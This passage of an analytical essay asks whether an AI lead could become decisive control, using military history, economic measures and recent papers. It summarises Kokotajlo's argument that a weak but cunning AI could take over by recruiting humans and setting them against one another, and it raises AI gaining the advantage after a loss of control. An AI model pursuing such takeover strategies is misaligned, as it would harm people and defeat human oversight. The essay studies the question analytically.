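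The model also keeps the strength of each effect constant, but in reality a follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. RAND acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a lead that widens forever in the model might level off at a large but finite size. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace any worker and never escapes control, and leaves alliances and military power out of the model. The simulations therefore show how an economic lead could compound, but not whether the leader could use it to control anyone.

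### Winning battles and losing wars

We can test both measures against military history, since we know who won the battles and who ended up with the territory. The Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC and defeated Rome in three major battles in about two years. Ancient historians put the Roman dead at Cannae, the last of the three, at roughly 50,000 to 70,000.

Hannibal spent about fifteen years in Italy without taking Rome, though someone who scored him by win probability would have expected Rome to fall. Rome and its allies had more than 700,000 men who could fight, by the count of the Greek historian Polybius, so they lost no more than about a tenth of their manpower even at Cannae. Several of Rome's allies changed sides, but most did not. The Romans raised new armies, avoided large battles with Hannibal himself, and recaptured the cities that had joined him. They also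 conquered Carthage's territory in Spain, which had supplied silver and soldiers. Hannibal lost at Zama, near Carthage, in 202 BC.

Napoleon won most of his roughly sixty battles, and for several years his wins made later ones easier. After he defeated Austria and Prussia between 1805 and 1807, he could demand money and soldiers from much of Europe. Around half of the more than 600,000 men who invaded Russia with him in 1812 came from outside France. He reached Moscow but lost most of that army, and Prussia and Austria then joined his enemies.

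His opponents had also learned from their defeats. In 1813 they agreed to retreat when Napoleon commanded in person and to attack his marshals instead. In February 1814 he won four battles in six days, but he gave up the throne less than two months later. He would have scored very highly on win probability that February, although by then each victory used up soldiers he could not replace.

### How small forces took empires

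The Spanish conquests in the Americas, by contrast, did lead to lasting control. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by Kokotajlo, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, when the Aztec Empire had several million people. Two years later, he attacked its capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage, and gave orders through him.

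In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A small force doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory can bring it allies for the next battle. Cortés's wins compounded this way, but Hannibal's didn't, because he won over too few of Rome's allies. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with few resources and a moderate advantage in technology and cunning might also take over by recruiting people and turning them against one another.

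Disease makes the comparison less convincing. The first commenter on *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argued that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause of the Spanish victories. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and many other leaders before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons had then fought a civil war. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo responded by limiting the essay's claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

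Kokotajlo's best evidence against the disease explanation is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. He seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1515 without help from an epidemic, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. But taking ports is much easier than taking empires, particularly for a country with better ships. Albuquerque also failed to capture Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. His campaigns show that a small force could take major ports without the help of disease, but not that Cortés or Pizarro could have conquered empires without it.

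Local allies complicate the lesson as well. At the final attack on the Aztec capital, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army. His allies from the city of Tlaxcala saw themselves as using a few well-armed foreigners to defeat an old enemy. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled the whole region. This may be the most relevant part of the story for people who plan to use a powerful AI against a rival, since an ally can come to rule them without defeating them in battle.

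Empires do not keep growing through conquest forever. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter observed that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and then split within a generation. Long distances, different languages and quarrels among the rulers made each new territory harder to hold. Kokotajlo agreed that empires become harder to maintain as they grow, but argued that most conquests were still a net gain. AI could weaken some of these limits, since copies of one system could communicate instantly and might not quarrel over who should rule.

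### Why large economies can lose wars

A country can also lose a war to one with a smaller economy. China had a far larger population and economy than Britain, but Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42 and took Hong Kong, a large payment and access to five ports. Britain and France defeated China again in a second war that ended in 1860.

The political scientist Michael Beckley explains such results in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He distinguishes a country's gross resources, which are everything it produces, from its net resources, which are what remains after it has fed, policed and protected its people. A poor country with a huge population may produce a lot but have little to spare for war. Since nobody has good historical figures for these costs, Beckley multiplies a country's total output by its output per person. If two countries have the same output but one has four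 times as many people, the less populous country scores four times as high.

Beckley compared this net measure with gross ones, such as total output, using wars and disputes that involved great powers over the past two centuries. The net measure predicted the winners more accurately. When Beckley reran recent studies from leading journals that had used gross measures, the net measure fitted the data better in most of them.

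The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for Britain and China show how much the choice matters. Output is in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, and the last column is scaled so that China's net score in 1820 is 100.

| | Total output | Output per person | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China, 1820** | $229 billion | $600 | 100 |
| **Britain, 1820** | $36 billion | $1,706 | 45 |
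| **China, 1870** | $190 billion | $530 | 73 |
| **Britain, 1870** | $100 billion | $3,190 | 233 |

If both countries changed at a steady rate between these dates, their net scores were about equal in 1840, when China's total output was still nearly four times Britain's. The net measure therefore suggests an even first war and a British advantage in the second, while total output favors China in both. The net measure does not fully explain the first war, because Britain fought it on the other side of the world with a small part of its forces. Warships, including steamers that could travel up rivers, let Britain choose where to attack. Britain never tried to govern all of China, so its victories did not amount to complete control.

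Beckley's distinction matters for the models of Davidson and Sytsma, which compare countries by total output or income. A country with 60% of world output might have much more or less than 60% of the resources available for a conflict. AI could widen the gap between the two shares. Machines need electricity and repairs but not schools, pensions or food, so an economy that grew by adding machines could have an unusually large share of its output to spare. Because most of its workers would be machines, output per person would be a poor guide to the costs Beckley wants to subtract.

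### How far ahead does the leader have to be?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the first actor to build AGI may not win everything, though the race is often described that way. Suppose AI develops through numbered levels of capability. An actor at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. No single level would then be decisive, and the leader would have to get many levels ahead and stay there.

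Elo ratings show how small advantages could add up. If each level were worth 50 rating points, an AI one level ahead would have an expected score of 57%, and an AI fifteen levels ahead would have 99%. The 50 points are only an illustration, since nobody has measured AI systems in a contest for control of the world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. Adding more computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller improvements, which would make it easier to catch up to the frontier than to advance it. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of security, where level five means being able to stop the best-funded state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A country that expected to fall under a rival's control might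 also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

These obstacles don't rule out a large lead. A stolen model is of limited use to a country without enough chips to run it, and it will soon be out of date if the leader is improving quickly. An intelligence explosion could also carry the leader through many levels before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have a decisive strategic advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI takeover, since the AI itself could then have the advantage.

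Their payoff figures also support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Because a decisive advantage is uncertain, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the value of mutual restraint. But a country whose rival races gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it doesn't, so racing is at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

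### The limits of genius and speed in war

Even a large lead in intelligence might not bring easy victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an analysis for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) gives separate reasons to doubt the value of better decisions and of faster ones.

Better decisions help less against an opponent who is hard to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player wins only a third of the time, on average, against someone who chooses at random. Weisiger argues that armies also learn to be unpredictable, so a perfect strategist would still lose fairly often. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the French and British had realised this sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers.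 An AGI might choose the best gamble available and still lose.

Randomness protects the weaker side only if that side has some good options to choose among. An army with spears cannot defeat one with machine guns by being unpredictable. France's defeat in 1940 also shows that one successful gamble can be enough to defeat a country, since France surrendered after six weeks and could not recover without its allies. Weisiger's argument is therefore strongest when the two sides have similar weapons and the loser can survive a few defeats.

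Weisiger thinks AGI could help most in cyberwarfare, but points out that countries already protect critical systems by keeping them off the internet, and that no AI could reliably get around this. Still, Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were not connected to the internet, probably by getting in on a USB drive. But that attack needed careful preparation against a single target, and disabling a whole country this way would be far harder.

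Speed has limits because opponents adapt and equipment runs out. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Modern firepower destroys so much equipment that an army run by AGI would constantly need new drones and vehicles, and could advance only as fast as its factories replaced them. But if AI also ran the factories, it might speed up production.

Weisiger's last objection is that a military victory may not bring lasting control. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months, and in 2021 the Taliban took Kabul again. In Iraq, US forces reached Baghdad in three weeks but could not establish the kind of government they wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would have changed this, because people who suspected that a message came from an enemy AI might resist even harder.

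Both occupations depended on local people to staff the police, the army and the government. A victor that could do this work with machines would need much less local cooperation, and might outlast the kind of resistance that wore down the United States. It would still have to protect the machines and their power supply from sabotage.
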